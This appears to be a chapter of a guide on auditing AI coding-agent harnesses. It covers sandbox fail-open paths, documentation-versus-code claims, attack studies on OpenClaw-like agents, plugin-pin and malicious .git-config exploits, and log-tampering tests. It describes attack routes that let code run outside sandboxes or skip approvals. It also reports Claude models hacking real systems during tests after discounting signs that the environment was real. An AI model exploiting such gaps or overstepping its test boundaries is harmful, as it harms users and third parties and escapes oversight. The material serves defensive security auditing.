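Codex sandboxes commands by default. If Bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex uses a bundled copy. OpenAI explains that Codex shows a warning at start-up when it can't find Bubblewrap or when the bundled copy can't create the isolation it needs. On version 1 of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL1), where Bubblewrap can't work, Codex rejects commands that need it, according to OpenAI's *codex-core*. Such commands previously failed with an obscure Bubblewrap error, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*. They weren't running unprotected, so the check mainly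 made the message clearer.

On native Windows, Codex refuses to run if its sandbox can't enforce certain file restrictions exactly, instead of running with weaker ones. This is a good rule for fallbacks. Codex follows it on Linux too, where it uses an older isolation method only if it would enforce the same policy. OpenAI also added a retry for systems that don't let Bubblewrap mount `/proc`, a folder with information about running processes. An auditor should compare the retry with the normal sandbox and record any protection lost.

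For Gemini CLI, the auditor has to find out from the pinned source what happens when the sandbox or a hook fails, starting with the `SandboxManager` class. Barbaste and colleagues list Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor and LXC as its options on Linux, so the code has to choose between them. The auditor should check whether the code returns an error or runs the command without a sandbox when none of them works. For hooks, the auditor should find the function that starts the hook process and check what it returns when the hook crashes, times out or sends an unreadable reply. Gemini CLI's approval modes don't answer either question, because they determine what needs approval when everything is working.

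### Accidents, documented choices and protections that are off

A command can run without a check because of a bug, a deliberate decision or a setting nobody turned on. The audit report should distinguish these causes because each needs a different repair.

| Kind | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | `ask_gate` returns "allow" after an error | A defect, with its root cause and a code change |
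| Documented choice | Claude Code runs commands when its sandbox can't start | A disclosed risk, with the setting that changes it |
| Protection that is off | Claude Code's sandbox before the user enables it | A gap in the configuration; nothing has failed |

Documentation is the best evidence that a fail-open path is deliberate. Without it, the auditor can look for a test that expects the action to proceed, a comment that gives a reason, or a setting that reverses the behaviour. A neighbouring branch that blocks the action in a similar case suggests that the path is an accident. A documented choice can still be a defect if it contradicts another promise, such as a statement in the security guide that every command runs in the sandbox.

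Claude Code's feature for hiding credentials has both fail-closed and fail-open defaults. Users can set it to replace a secret in a file with a placeholder, so that sandboxed commands can't read the real value. If the file is too large or isn't ordinary text, Claude Code blocks access to it. But if the user's pattern finds no secret in the file, Claude Code on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default. Anthropic explains that the secret may legitimately be absent, and recommends the `deny` option when the pattern might miss a secret that is there. This default is reasonable for a file that only sometimes holds a secret, but a small mistake in the pattern could expose a password.

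Anthropic's Claude Code is mostly cautious with network addresses. If an entry in a list of forbidden hosts is ambiguous, it blocks every address the entry could mean. But if it can't parse the entry at all, it blocks nothing. It would be safer to refuse to start in that case, because a typo there removes a protection the user asked for.

Documented choices still matter because users may not have read the documentation. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents similar to OpenClaw and found that several protections failed in practice, and that running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. An audit for a particular company should therefore judge the settings that company uses, even if the manual lists every risky default.

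### The case for failing open

The main argument for failing open is availability, since a harness that fails closed stops work whenever a gate is down. Some hooks also have nothing to do with permission, and it would be silly to block the agent because a hook that only formats code or counts tool calls has crashed. It is therefore better to set whether each hook fails open or closed than to apply one rule to all of them.

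A stronger argument is that people remove checks that get in their way. In a post about automated code review, OpenAI argues that even technically sound defences often fail because they are impractical. Claw Times reports that frequent approval requests during OpenAI's own use of Codex led developers to switch off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve actions they didn't understand. Anthropic also warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving.

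Sandboxes cause the same problem. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists failures that look like unrelated bugs, such as an error about a network address already being in use. Hartherz's *Claude Code Sandbox* recommends giving sandboxed commands access to all of the computer's Unix sockets, which programs use to communicate with each other. Hartherz's team accepts the risk because Claude Code otherwise couldn't run tests in the sandbox and would have to run outside it more often. *Linux sandbox*, a report on Google's AI developer forum, describes an agent whose sandbox broke during setup, so every command failed. After several retries, the agent asked the user to run the command by hand, which would have meant running it without a sandbox.

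These examples are good evidence that a check should interrupt people as little as possible. They are weaker evidence for failing open, because most involve checks that were too strict when working normally, and letting commands through during an outage wouldn't make those checks less annoying. Failing open also creates the false sense of security that MITRE describes, whereas a user who switches a check off knows it is off.

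Codex's reviewer shows that a gate can fail closed without constantly interrupting people. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. However, Vaughan describes sessions that stall until someone intervenes when the reviewer returns no verdict. For most harnesses that can change files or send data, failing closed seems worth an occasional stall.

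A degraded mode can reduce that disruption. All four harnesses from the big model developers (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) already have a read-only planning mode. A harness could switch to a similar mode when its classifier stops answering, so that the agent can keep studying the code and preparing changes. In the sample harness, `check_permission` could let `read_file` proceed without the classifier if the other two gates allow it, and make every other tool wait.

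The harness should choose the tools for this mode by what they can do, since their names can be misleading. A web fetch tool only reads pages, but the URL it requests can send private data to an outside server, so its calls should wait too. The interface should show that the classifier is down so that the user understands the delay and the administrator knows to fix it. When the classifier recovers, the harness should send every waiting call through all three gates again, since the files and permissions may have changed.

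## Checking security documentation against the code

By this stage the auditor knows which checks a harness runs and what happens when one fails. The next step is to compare this with the security documentation. Users may decide how much freedom to give an agent based on a sentence like "commands run in a sandbox". If that sentence is wrong, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid, even if the code works as its developers intended.

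### Collecting the statements

The auditor copies out every statement about protection and notes which document it came from. The README usually has the strongest statements, with no exceptions given. The security policy explains which problems the developers accept as vulnerabilities, the threat model lists the attackers they considered, and the configuration reference gives the defaults. Release notes record when the developers added, changed or removed a protection. The auditor also includes statements from approval dialogs and settings menus, since more people probably read those than a threat model. A search for words such as "never", "always", "only", "isolated" and "approval" finds many of the statements.

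The documentation has to describe the pinned version. A vendor's website often covers only the newest release, so the auditor should use the documentation in the repository at the pinned commit, where it exists, and save a dated copy of anything that is only on the website.

### Rewriting a sentence as a claim

To become a security claim that code or a test can show true or false, a documented statement needs a subject, a condition and a scope. "Commands run in a sandbox" has only a subject, and a vague one. For the sample harness, the full claim might be:

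- Subject: every process that `run_command` starts, including child processes
- Condition: any supported operating system, with default settings
- Scope: the process can't write outside the project folder

The condition is broad because the README doesn't mention any exceptions. When a sentence is ambiguous, the auditor should start with the meaning an ordinary user would take from it and note any narrower meaning the developers might defend. The auditor should split a sentence with two promises, such as "asks before deleting files or sending email", into two claims. If a sentence can't be turned into a claim, such as "Secure by design", the auditor should list it as untestable instead of guessing what it means.

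To find the code that enforces a documented claim, the auditor searches for the setting names and error messages that the documentation mentions. The auditor then checks that the code runs under the condition the claim states, that its result changes what the harness does, and that it covers every call site in the claim's scope. The auditor will already know much of this from the call-site table and the search for fail-open paths.

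Each claim then gets one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Holds | The code enforces the claim in every case within its scope |
| Holds only under conditions | The code enforces it, but only with a setting, platform or tool that the sentence doesn't mention |
| Not enforced | Nothing in the code makes the claim true, although it may often be true in practice |
| Contradicted | In normal operation, the code does something that the claim rules out |
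| Cannot be determined | The answer depends on something outside the pinned source |

Suppose version 1.5 of the sample harness adds an optional sandbox for shell commands but still has the defects from the earlier examples. Five sentences from its documentation could produce these results:

| Sentence | Security claim | What the code shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A turn makes at most 50 model calls" (configuration reference) | `run_turn` calls the model no more than 50 times, whatever starts the turn | The loop counts every call, `query_model` never retries, and both entry points use `run_turn` | Holds |
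| "Commands run in a sandbox" (README) | On every supported system, with default settings, no process that `run_command` starts can write outside the project folder | The sandbox works only on Linux, and only after the user sets `sandbox = true` | Holds only under conditions |
| "The agent never deletes files outside the project" (security policy) | `delete_file` refuses every path outside the project folder | The system prompt contains this rule, but `delete_file` removes whatever path it receives | Not enforced |
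| "The agent never sends email without your approval" (threat model) | Every call to `send_email` follows an approval by the user | `on_schedule` calls `send_email` without asking | Contradicted |
| "Our servers delete your prompts after 30 days" (README) | No copy of a prompt remains on the developers' servers after 30 days | The repository doesn't contain the server's code | Cannot be determined |

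The sentence about deletion may be true in nearly every session, because models usually follow their instructions, but the one about email is false every time a scheduled job runs.

Developers can fix a mismatch by changing either the code or the documentation. For the sandbox, they could write "On Linux, shell commands run in a sandbox if you turn it on", which would help users the same day. For the email, changing the documentation would be a poor fix because users who schedule jobs presumably want the promised protection.

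### Why documentation and code disagree

When a protection exists only in the prompt, the documentation and the system prompt often contain nearly the same sentence. The auditor can search the prompt files for key words from each security claim in the documentation, then look for code that enforces it.

Other protections exist but are off by default. Nanobot, a small open-source agent similar to OpenClaw, supports sandboxing only on Linux. According to Pirch and colleagues, its developers leave sandboxing off so that the default settings also work on Windows and macOS, and the README recommends turning it on. The claim that Nanobot supports sandboxing is therefore true, but users who keep the default settings run it without a sandbox.

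A protection may also cover only some tools. GitHub's content exclusion keeps chosen files out of Copilot's completions and chat, but *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* quotes GitHub's statement that Copilot CLI and the agent mode of Copilot Chat don't support it. The paper also quotes a warning from Cursor, another vendor of coding tools, that its agent can still access files users list in `.cursorignore` through terminal and MCP tools. Both vendors disclose the gap, but a company that excluded its files before its developers started using agents could easily miss it.

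Developers sometimes remove or weaken a protection without updating the documentation. For example, OpenCode version 2 has a looser default for files outside the project, so an older guide would be misleading. An auditor can search for a removed function with `git log -S` followed by the function's name, which lists the commits that changed how many times the name appears in the code. These usually include the commit that removed the function.

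Finally, the documentation may describe a protection that the developers have only planned. Design documents often use the present tense for features that don't exist yet. One sign is a setting that the configuration reference lists but no code reads.

### A test of four agents' protections

Pirch and colleagues tested whether the protections that developers claim for their agents work in practice. In their study of May 2026, they sorted agents like OpenClaw into four groups and chose the one with the most GitHub stars from each:

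- OpenClaw, which aims for a wide range of features
- IronClaw, a reimplementation that puts security first
- Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container

They kept the default settings wherever possible, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox as its README recommends.

The study has 16 attacks, each aimed at one kind of protection. For example, they test whether one user can read another user's data and whether an outsider can change the agent's settings. In eleven attacks, the attacker can only send the agent messages. In the other five, the attacker supplies a skill, which is a package of instructions that may also contain programs.

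An agent's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack worked, and a later step may undo the effect before anyone looks. Pirch and colleagues therefore monitored each agent from outside with eBPF, a Linux kernel facility for observing events such as file writes and network traffic. The monitor had to follow every child process and also Docker, because containers start under Docker's process instead of the agent's. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same clean snapshot before every run. A run ended when the monitor detected the target event or time ran out. Each attack had up to three trials and counted as successful if any worked.

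The table gives the number of successful attacks, with those that didn't apply to an agent in brackets.

| Protection under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and added code | 2 | 2 | 0 (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
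| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 (4) | 7 (1) | 11 |

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, even though its developers have published a formal threat model. Pirch and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps between the documented security roadmap and the code. All four agents let one user extract another's data and would send unsolicited messages to outsiders.

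A documented protection may cover only some of a harness's tools. IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox that limits their web requests to a list of permitted addresses, but the sandbox applies only to tools that IronClaw calls directly, not to those it reaches through an MCP server. So the attack that fetched an arbitrary address succeeded. An auditor would look for every tool that can make a web request without a check against the list.

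The totals are less useful for ranking the agents. Nanobot blocked all five sandboxing attacks using a sandbox that is off by default, while OpenClaw faced the same attacks without a sandbox, so the difference between their totals partly reflects their settings. IronClaw and Nanobot have the same total, but IronClaw's is out of 12 applicable attacks and Nanobot's is out of 15.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail in all three trials about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Results also depend on the model. The main experiment used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked on OpenClaw, compared with six of the original seven on IronClaw. They didn't rewrite the OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5, so attacks better adapted to it might have succeeded.

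The new model refused more often, but OpenClaw's code was no safer than before. When a model refuses, the auditor can't see what the harness would have done with the tool call. To test a claim about the code, the auditor can replace the model with a stub, a few lines of code that always return the forbidden call.

The study also covers only one messaging channel per agent, and its 16 attacks are not exhaustive. All the virtual machines ran Linux, and NemoClaw needed a modified copy because of a set-up bug. These limits don't weaken the finding that particular protections failed.

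### A scanner that recognises one spelling

OpenClaw has a component that audits code for security problems, including calls to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. Pirch and colleagues found that it recognises only one of the valid layouts for such a call, so a claim that the component detects calls to `eval` is true only for code written in that layout.

The scanner fails because it compares text, and JavaScript code can be written in many ways without changing its meaning. Parsing the code with a JavaScript parser and flagging every reference to `eval` in the result would fix this. A program can still run text as code by other means, so the documentation should present the scanner as an aid to review.

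This defect is easy to miss in an audit because the scanner exists, runs and has an effect. A unit test with one typical call would pass. The auditor should write several harmless programs that do the same thing in different ways and check that the scanner flags them all.

### Plugins that did not match their pins

Many harnesses let users install plugins from a marketplace. A plugin can change after someone has reviewed it, and the security company AIR has reported that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them. To prevent such changes, the marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit. Users then rely on the claim that the harness installs exactly the code that the reviewer saw.

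In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that this claim was false for Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned commit, but none checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the harness install different code without any action by the user, while the harness still reported the pinned version.

The repair is to check the result as well as the request. In the sample harness, it might look like this:

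```python
def install_plugin(source, pinned_hash):
    folder = download(source, pinned_hash)
    if commit_on_disk(folder) != pinned_hash:
        delete_folder(folder)
        raise PluginError("Downloaded code does not match the pinned commit")
    register(folder)
```

`commit_on_disk` uses Git to get the full hash of the commit now in the folder. The folder needs checking because a harness can fetch the right commit and still end up with other code on disk, as Gemini CLI could. Automatic updates need the same check. To test the check, the auditor replaces `download` with a stand-in that delivers a different commit and confirms that `install_plugin` refuses it.

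An auditor could easily have misjudged this claim, because a search for the pinned hash finds code that reads it and passes it to Git, which looks like enforcement. The code never compares the hash with what Git returns, and an auditor notices this only by asking what would happen if the two didn't match. Auditors who pin their own copy of a repository should make the same comparison before they start reading.

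*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Anthropic had fixed the defect in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Anthropic was already shipping a later version in July, so its fix apparently came out well before AIR published. Every verdict needs a version number because the same sentence about pinned plugins can be false for one version and true for another.

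AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it describes as unaffected, so it benefits if readers take the problem seriously. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the defect was real. AIR is probably right that a marketplace can't fully solve it, because the harness turns the pin into files on the user's disk.

### Documentation that admits what is missing

Pi's security documentation, by contrast, states which protections Pi lacks, such as a defence against prompt injection through a project's instruction files.

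An auditor can also check statements that a protection is absent. Confirming that each one is still accurate is usually quick. An outdated admission does less harm than an outdated claim of protection, since the user has a protection they didn't know about. The auditor then compares the list of absent protections with the call-site table. If an action has no gate and the documentation doesn't mention the gap, the list is incomplete, and the omission is worth reporting.

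Documenting the gap doesn't protect Pi's users from a malicious instruction file, but it lets them decide to run Pi in a container. Someone who believes that a sandbox is already running has no reason to do that.

### When the boundary is outside the code

Some claims depend on machines and networks that the repository doesn't describe. For example, an auditor who has read all of a harness's code may still not know whether the computer it runs on can reach the internet.

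Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 went wrong at this kind of boundary. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covered four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test by the company Irregular, which was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

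The description of a simulation was a statement about protection, and it appeared only in the prompt. For a claim such as "the test environment has no internet access", the right verdict from source code alone is "cannot be determined". Somebody has to test the environment itself, for example with a check before every run:

```python
def start_evaluation(task):
    if can_connect(TEST_SERVER):        # a server that the testers own
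        raise RuntimeError("The test environment can reach the internet")
    run_agent(task)
```

This check fails open if the test server is down, because `can_connect` then returns false and the evaluation starts whether or not the environment is isolated. The testers should first confirm from another network that the server is answering. Other routes may be open even if the connection to that server is blocked, so the testers should also read the firewall's rules and test any proxy or package mirror that the environment can use. The firewall should log outgoing connections during the run, because someone may change the network after the check.

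### Claims about what an agent did

Some statements in security documentation can describe either the code or past events. "A person approves every external email" could mean that the harness has an approval gate, which an auditor can check in the source. It could also mean that a person approved every email the agent sent last month. An auditor can't confirm that from the source, even if the code is correct, because someone may have run a different version or changed the settings.

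According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a claim of this kind can be checked only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor then finds that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

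The paper applies this to six common claims:

| Claim | Records that settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the documented one | Version identifiers from the run for the model, the tool schemas and each control, such as the approval gate | Whether documentation of the model also covers the controls |
| The agent logs every external action | The agent's log, with each action's arguments, matched in both directions against an independent record | Whether an action avoided every recorded path |
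| A person approves every external transmission | Permissions from an authorization server that cover each action and its arguments and were valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows a stated policy | The policy text in force, and the records for the logging and approval claims | Whether the agent obeyed rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
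| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures, a checkpoint that another party holds, and an independent record of the actions | Events that no second record covers |
| An evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact versions, a repeatable run, and results for each data source next to a trivial baseline | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

The last row gives a baseline because a score can look good even when it is only slightly higher than a trivial method's. On Zhao's own benchmark, a set of detection rules scores 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, while flagging every configuration as dangerous scores 0.601.

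Zhao works through the email claim with invented records. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments that the agent sends outside the company in March. Before the agent sends each one, a signed-in person must approve a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries.

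On 6 March the agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent logs the confirmation and the gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. The click doesn't count, because the agent's own interface recorded it and it isn't tied to a grant. An auditor can't tell whether another email contradicts the claim, because the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, which may have contained a grant.

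Supporting the claim is much harder than contradicting it. Zhao proves this for a simple model in which the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and independent parties accurately record what they see. In this model, the agent's log for March would be the same whether every email had a grant or the agent sent one extra email without a grant and left it out of the log. Any rule that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the extra email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

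Signing the log doesn't reveal missing entries, because a signature covers only the entries that exist. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person who shares the account. In an experiment Zhao cites, researchers tampered with a harness's record of its own actions by omitting or inventing entries. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it, detected none of the 28 changes, while a log outside the harness revealed them all.

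These results suggest checking in the harness's code that the log contains each action's full arguments, the grant that covered it, and an identifier that also appears in the outside record, so that someone can match the two records. The agent should not be able to edit the log, since Pirch and colleagues' attack on log files succeeded against three of their four agents.

Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent, and the proofs apply only where an independent party sees every relevant action. Setting up an independent record takes work and creates a second copy of potentially private data. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed for the verdict and limiting who can read the record and how long the firm keeps it. For email or payments, a gateway or bank may already keep most of what an auditor needs. File edits on a developer's laptop usually have no second record, so a claim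 about every edit the agent made last month will often remain undecidable.

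## Confirming findings, reporting them and repeating the audit

Most of the suspected defects will have come from reading code. Conclusions drawn this way can be wrong, because an exception handler or a setting in another file may change the outcome. Before reporting a defect, the auditor should run the relevant code and see the defect happen.

### One fault and a scripted model

The easiest way to do this is to replace the model with a script that returns chosen tool calls, break one part of the harness, and check what happened on the machine. The test below uses pytest, a Python testing tool, to do this for the classifier timeout in the sample harness.

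```python
def allow(name, args, origin):
    return "allow"

def time_out(name, args, origin):
    raise TimeoutError("no reply from the classifier")

def command_ran(monkeypatch, folder, classifier):
    marker = folder / "marker.txt"
    replies = iter([
        tool_call("run_command", {"command": f"touch {marker}"}),
        final_reply("Done"),
    ])
    monkeypatch.setattr(harness, "query_model", lambda prompt: next(replies))
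    monkeypatch.setattr(harness, "GATES", (allow, classifier, allow))
    harness.run_turn("Create the marker file", harness.new_session())
    return marker.exists()

def test_approved_command_runs(monkeypatch, tmp_path):
    assert command_ran(monkeypatch, tmp_path, allow)

def test_classifier_timeout_blocks_command(monkeypatch, tmp_path):
    assert not command_ran(monkeypatch, tmp_path, time_out)
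```

The helpers `tool_call` and `final_reply` build responses in the format that `parse_calls` parses. With the original `ask_gate`, which returns "allow" after an error, the second test fails because the command creates the file. With the repaired version, both tests pass.

The first test is a control. It is needed because the second test would also pass if the command never ran for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled tool name or a sandbox that blocks writes to the temporary folder.

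The test replaces the whole `GATES` tuple because `check_permission` gets the functions from it. Replacing only `harness.classifier_gate` would leave the original function in the tuple, so the test would call the real classifier.

The other two gates have to allow the command, because if the written rules refused it, the test would pass even though the classifier gate fails open. For the same reason, the auditor should inject one fault at a time, working through the failures from the search for fail-open paths. The stand-in raises its error immediately, so this test covers only the code that calls the gate. To check the ten-second limit, another test should connect the real `classifier_gate` to a local server that accepts requests but never answers.

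The test looks for a file on disk and ignores the harness's log, because the harness might log a refusal and run the command anyway, or log nothing. The auditor can observe processes and network traffic by monitoring the operating system from outside, as Pirch and colleagues did. These tests should run on a disposable machine without real passwords, and the chosen action should be harmless.

A similar test works on a closed-source program. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, the blogger paddo (2026) checked whether Claude Code 2.1.259 would run a program named in an untrusted folder's Git settings. That program only added a timestamp to a marker file. The file stayed empty after Claude Code started, but running an ordinary Git command in the same folder added a line. This showed that the test setup worked and that Claude Code had not run the program.

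Replacing `query_model` skips the code that handles the provider's replies. If the harness lets users choose the provider's address, the auditor can instead run the script on a local server that uses the provider's format. The test then covers streaming and retries too.

### What clean runs prove

Some questions need a real model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. If the agent does something forbidden in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. When all n runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

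| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails more than half the time can still pass three runs in a row. Even after 300 clean runs, a harness that handles 2,000 similar requests a day could fail on about 20 of them.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Running one prompt 300 times gives little evidence about other prompts. An attacker can look for the input that works best, so the failure rate under attack can be higher than the rate measured on ordinary requests.

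A scripted model gives the same output on every run. In the timeout test, the same tool call therefore meets the same fault each time, so one run is enough to show how that code path behaves in that configuration. The harness itself can still vary between runs. Tests of cancellation or parallel tool calls may depend on which thread finishes first, so the auditor should force each order or repeat the test many times.

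A script can't show how often a real model would request the forbidden action, whether text on a web page could lead it to do so, or what it would try after a refusal. The auditor doesn't need to know any of this to test a claim that the harness blocks the action, but only runs with the real model can provide evidence that the agent rarely attempts it.

### Running two versions side by side

A test may show an unwanted effect without showing what caused it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents OSCAR, a system that addresses this problem for known flaws in the open-source libraries that agents use. OSCAR runs the same task with the vulnerable and fixed versions of a library, keeping the input, settings and outside services the same. It then compares the two runs, including their file and network access. Since the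 versions can also differ in unrelated ways, OSCAR checks whether a difference between the runs matches the behaviour that the patch was meant to remove.

Of 50 test cases, 28 had a real security effect. OSCAR identified 27 of the 28 and raised one false alarm. A simpler method, which checked only whether the agent's tool could reach the vulnerable code, found all 28 but also flagged 16 of the 22 harmless cases. In nine of those 16, the conditions that trigger the flaw were absent. In the other seven, some of the vulnerable behaviour occurred but had no effect on security. An auditor who reports every reachable flaw as exploitable would raise the same kind of false alarm.

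The comparison run matters too. When Ji and colleagues left out the fixed version, false alarms rose from one to five.

OSCAR was also applied to five harnesses, including OpenCode and Goose, inside a research system called ARIS. A scan of 5,941 dependency entries led to 25 cases where normal use could reach a known flaw. After three runs of each version, OSCAR found a real effect in nine of them. In four of the nine, the tool's result showed no sign of the effect. For example, a screenshot tool saved a file outside its permitted folder, which an auditor reading only the agent's transcript would have missed. In the other five, the effect reached the model's prompt, in three of them as a stored credential.

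The researchers set up the triggering conditions themselves, so nine out of 25 is not the rate in everyday use. In the other 16 cases, OSCAR either found no attributable effect or didn't have enough evidence, and a different input might still trigger the flaw.

OSCAR can find effects deep in libraries that an auditor of the harness would never have time to read, but it needs a known flaw with a fix to compare against, so it can't find new defects. An auditor can find a new defect, such as the sample harness's unapproved email, by reading the code. The auditor can then borrow OSCAR's design by running the same test at the pinned commit and again with only the repair applied. If the first run fails and the second passes, the auditor has good evidence for both the cause and the repair.

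### Auditing complete runs

HarnessAudit runs real models on 210 complete tasks, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote for eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are ordinary, such as processing a refund. In the main experiment, a team of agents shares each task. Hidden rules specify which tools and records each agent may use and what it may tell the others. The data includes plausible but forbidden records. After each run, a program compares the recorded actions with the rules.

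The study covers ten configurations: seven models in OpenClaw, two in Claude Code and one in Codex. The table shows five of them, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Harness and model | Task completion | Respect for boundaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
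| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Gemini's overall score is the highest of the ten, although the paper's text wrongly gives the highest as 0.32. No configuration scored above 0.24 for resisting instructions planted in tool results. The models are no longer the newest, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The most useful result is that when agents made mistakes, they usually chose a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong record, such as another customer's account. Reading the code might show that the gate permits the tool without checking whose account it is, but it would not show how often a model picks the wrong account.

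HarnessAudit hides its rules from the harness during the run, so the harness can't enforce them. Codex's lower score therefore doesn't show that its permission checks are weaker than OpenClaw's. The scoring also favours short runs, because each serious violation subtracts 0.30 from the score for its category, and four reduce that score to zero however many correct actions the agent took. Liu and colleagues attribute Codex's lower score to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in that harness.

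HarnessAudit misses any code path that its tasks don't reach, such as a clean-up routine that runs after a cancellation. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it also reads the agent's actions from the harness's own session logs. The final state of the database or project folder provides a partial check on those logs, but an unlogged web request could go unnoticed. HarnessAudit runs each task once by default, which is reasonable for an average over 210 tasks but gives weak evidence about any single task.

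### Writing the finding report

A finding report should let a maintainer reproduce the defect without asking the auditor anything. It builds on the evidence record and adds the claim, the consequence and the repair. This is the report for the classifier timeout:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the strict profile, every shell command needs approval from the rules, the classifier and the user (security guide) |
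| Pinned commit | Full hash; the shipped version 1.5 contains the same code |
| Path | `run_tool` calls `perform`, which calls `check_permission`; inside it, `ask_gate` returns "allow" after an error |
| Conditions | Strict profile on any operating system; the classifier fails; the other two gates allow the command |
| Consequence | The command runs with the user's privileges and without the classifier's review |
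| Severity | Medium, because harm requires both a classifier failure and a command that the rules and the user already allow |
| Repair | Treat an error as "unavailable", and run the command only if all three gates return exactly "allow" |
| Regression test | `test_classifier_timeout_blocks_command`, which fails at the pinned commit and passes after the repair |

The severity entry should include reasons, since a bare "medium" is hard to dispute or correct. Many public advisories add a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), for example, gives 7.7 to a flaw in how Claude Code handled worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. It also lists the affected versions, from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163, and the possible result, code running outside the sandbox, so users can tell whether to update.

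The claim and the assumed attacker need particular care, because maintainers may accept every technical detail and still reject the finding. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a malicious project could run code in Claude Code after the user clicked to trust its folder. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model because it regards that click as consent to the project's whole configuration. That reasoning would not apply if the code ran before the click, since the user would not yet have consented. In a case like TrustFall, the auditor can still check whether the dialog explains what the user is agreeing to.

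### Private disclosure

The auditor should report a finding privately, through the contact in the project's security policy, because a public bug report would also inform attackers. The auditor should include the finding report and a harmless test, propose a publication date, and ask when the maintainers expect to release a fix. The auditor should then run the test on the released version before telling anyone that the defect is fixed.

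On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold published eight flaws, which it called GitSpawn, in seven coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), four were still open that day. The agents automatically ran Git to inspect the folder they were in, and Git applied settings from that folder that could name a program to run. The program ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. Cloning a repository doesn't copy these settings, so an attack required the user to receive the folder another way, such as in an archive.

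The vendors' responses varied. OpenAI fixed Codex and published three advisories. Five of Manifold's reports were marked as duplicates, and paddo writes that Hermes's developers never assessed theirs despite being contacted six times through five channels. "Duplicate" means that somebody has already reported the flaw, but the flaw may still be unfixed. Anthropic closed one report in July as a duplicate of an internal ticket, and Manifold found the flaw still present on 1 September. An auditor who gets this answer should ask for the date of the fix and keep testing.

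Manifold published about six weeks after its last report, with four flaws still open. This gave attackers information, but it also warned users of products whose vendors had not acted. Manifold withheld the name of the setting behind Claude Code's open flaw, which seems a sensible compromise.

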